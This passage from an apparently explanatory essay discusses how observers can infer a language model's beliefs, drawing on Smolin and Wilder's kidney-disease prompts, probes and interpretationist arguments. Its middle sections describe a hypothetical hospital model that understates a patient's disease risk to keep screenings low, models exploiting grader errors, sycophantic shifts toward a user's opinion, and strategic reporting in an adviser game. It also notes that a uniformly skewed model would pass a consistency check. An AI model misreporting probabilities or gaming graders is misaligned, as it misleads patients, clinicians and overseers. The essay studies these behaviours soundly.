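Consistent answers are weaker evidence of an underlying belief when the prompts' format may have determined them. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a model with a single underlying belief gives consistent answers with probability 0.9, and a model without one does so with probability 0.3. Consistent answers then favour an underlying belief by three to one. If there is an even chance that the format determines the answers, in which case either kind of model is consistent with probability 0.5, the two probabilities become 0.7 and 0.4, and the ratio falls to 1.75 to 1.

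*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* concludes that evidence from inside the model can separate hypotheses that behaviour cannot. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), a study of how models make choices, likewise acknowledges that similar choices by a model and a person don't show that they share a mechanism, although different choices do show that their mechanisms differ. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue from studies of models' internals that models do more than imitate, but also find that models run quite different mechanisms in parallel.

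The required internal evidence is still rare. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers experiments that change a model's internal states the strongest evidence about its cognition, but finds that there are few of them and that they are mostly absent for models that act as agents.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model also leaves rival hypotheses open. Researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model is processing a true sentence. A successful probe might have found a representation of truth, or of what experts widely believe. It may also fail to distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A defence lawyer may accept a client's innocence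 throughout a trial but refuse to bet on it. Friedman and Duede would distinguish the two by varying the practical stakes and checking whether the system still treats the claim as true.

Smolin and Wilder's prompts provide a small test of whether a model believes a patient is healthy or merely accepts it. The prompts varied how bad it was to miss the disease, from 2 to 19 times as bad as needless screening. If a capable model merely accepted that the patient was healthy, we would expect that to change as the stakes rose. But a single z predicted the decisions well across the different stakes. This is some evidence against mere acceptance, although the stakes were only hypothetical.

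### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Interpretationists have a more direct reply to the underdetermination objection. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss whether language models only pass on human text, as a printing press does. They point out that interpretationists can credit the models with beliefs and intentions. On this view, if a belief of 0.15 predicts everything a model would say and do about the patient, then the model has that belief. Finding out whether it reached the figure by estimating risk or by imitating doctors would only explain how it came to have the belief.

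DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that the view attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. Whether or not that is right, if two processes would give the same probability after every prompt, the observer has nothing further to predict.

The objection still applies to prompts she hasn't tried. Two processes may agree on all 16 outputs for this patient but disagree when someone asks about a child or writes in another language. She can test more kinds of prompt, as Smolin and Wilder did with new domains, but she can't test them all. Knowing the internal process could help her predict where the agreement will end.

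### A system that answers strategically

Researchers can pay people to report their probabilities honestly. Under one common rule, a person who reports the probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. The person's expected payment is highest when x is the probability they actually believe. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Smolin and Wilder's bets were also for imaginary points, so a model's bets can match its stated probability without showing that either is sincere.

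Suppose a hospital's model would give the man a 0.6 probability of disease if nothing depended on its answer, but its developers have rewarded it for keeping the number of screenings low. It answers all 16 prompts as though the probability were 0.15. The formula would fit these answers very well and put z near 0.15. That number would measure the probability the model presents, so it would predict the model's answers to similar questions, but not its behaviour where understating the probability brings no reward.

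Friedl and colleagues explain that developers who sometimes grade answers incorrectly may reward dishonesty by accident, and that a system that learns what causes these mistakes may have an incentive to exploit them.

A simpler distortion occurs when a model defers to the person asking. *BASIL* (2025), a study of sycophancy, gives the example of a model that assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.7, then 0.95 after the user states an opinion but gives no new evidence. An observer can detect this by asking the question with and without the opinion, if she knows or suspects what the model is responding to.

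The observer can sometimes undo a distortion as well. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game based on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's economic model. An adviser knows a quantity and reports it to a receiver, but wants the receiver to act as though it were higher by a fixed amount b. In the standard version, the quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If b is 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3".

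By default, the models announced the true value plus b instead of playing the equilibrium, so a receiver who had learned the pattern could subtract b and recover the truth. When the researchers told them how many messages the equilibrium had, the strongest reasoning model stated the equilibrium's exact intervals in 84 to 99 percent of its messages. From those messages, an observer would learn only which interval the value lay in.

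Quantities inferred from a fitted formula can be wrong even when the analysis was registered in advance and passes its own internal checks. In the same study, such an analysis sorted the models into types that turned out to be false, and the researchers discovered the mistake only by scoring the raw answers directly.

Smolin and Wilder use a check that might expose some pretence, based on a condition that Khurram Yamin and colleagues derived for approximately rational agents. Among patients with the same inferred belief, those the model chooses to screen should be no more likely to have the disease than those it doesn't. If they are more likely to have it, the model's decisions draw on information that z leaves out. For the highly capable models, the average discrepancy was below 5 percent of the disease's prevalence. But a model that skewed every answer in the same way would pass this check,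 because its decisions would reveal no more than its stated probabilities do.

### Two ways to predict one diagnosis

Suppose a company plans to train a new medical model, and an observer wants to predict what probability of kidney disease it will give the 70-year-old man. If she relies on the model's evidence, she has to know what the training texts say about kidney disease in older people without diabetes, how the company will train the model, and how the prompt will describe the patient. She might start from the share of patients in the survey who have the disease, about 18 percent among Smolin and Wilder's test cases, and adjust it for his age and lack of other risk factors. She can make this forecast before the model exists, but she can't check it until someone runs the model.

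An observer who relies on a model's answers needs to know nothing about its training data, but she has to wait until the model is available and get permission to question it. Smolin and Wilder used about 320 cases to fit their formula for each model in each domain. Because they fitted every model separately, they give no reason to think that an observer could reuse the result when the company replaces the model. She can, however, check her method the same day by predicting answers she hasn't yet seen, though this doesn't test whether the model is sincere.

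A forecast from the evidence could give her a reason to doubt the hospital's model. If the medical literature it learned from implied a probability near 0.6 for a patient like this one, its consistent answers of 0.15 would look suspicious. They wouldn't prove that the model was hiding anything, because it might have learned the literature badly.

Once the model is running, she can also combine the two methods. Suppose she infers a probability of 0.15, and a doctor then adds a blood test result to the prompt that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. A Bayesian would move to 0.41. A model that updated too little, like those Imran and colleagues tested, might reach only about 0.26. She can then ask the model for its new probability and see which forecast was closer.
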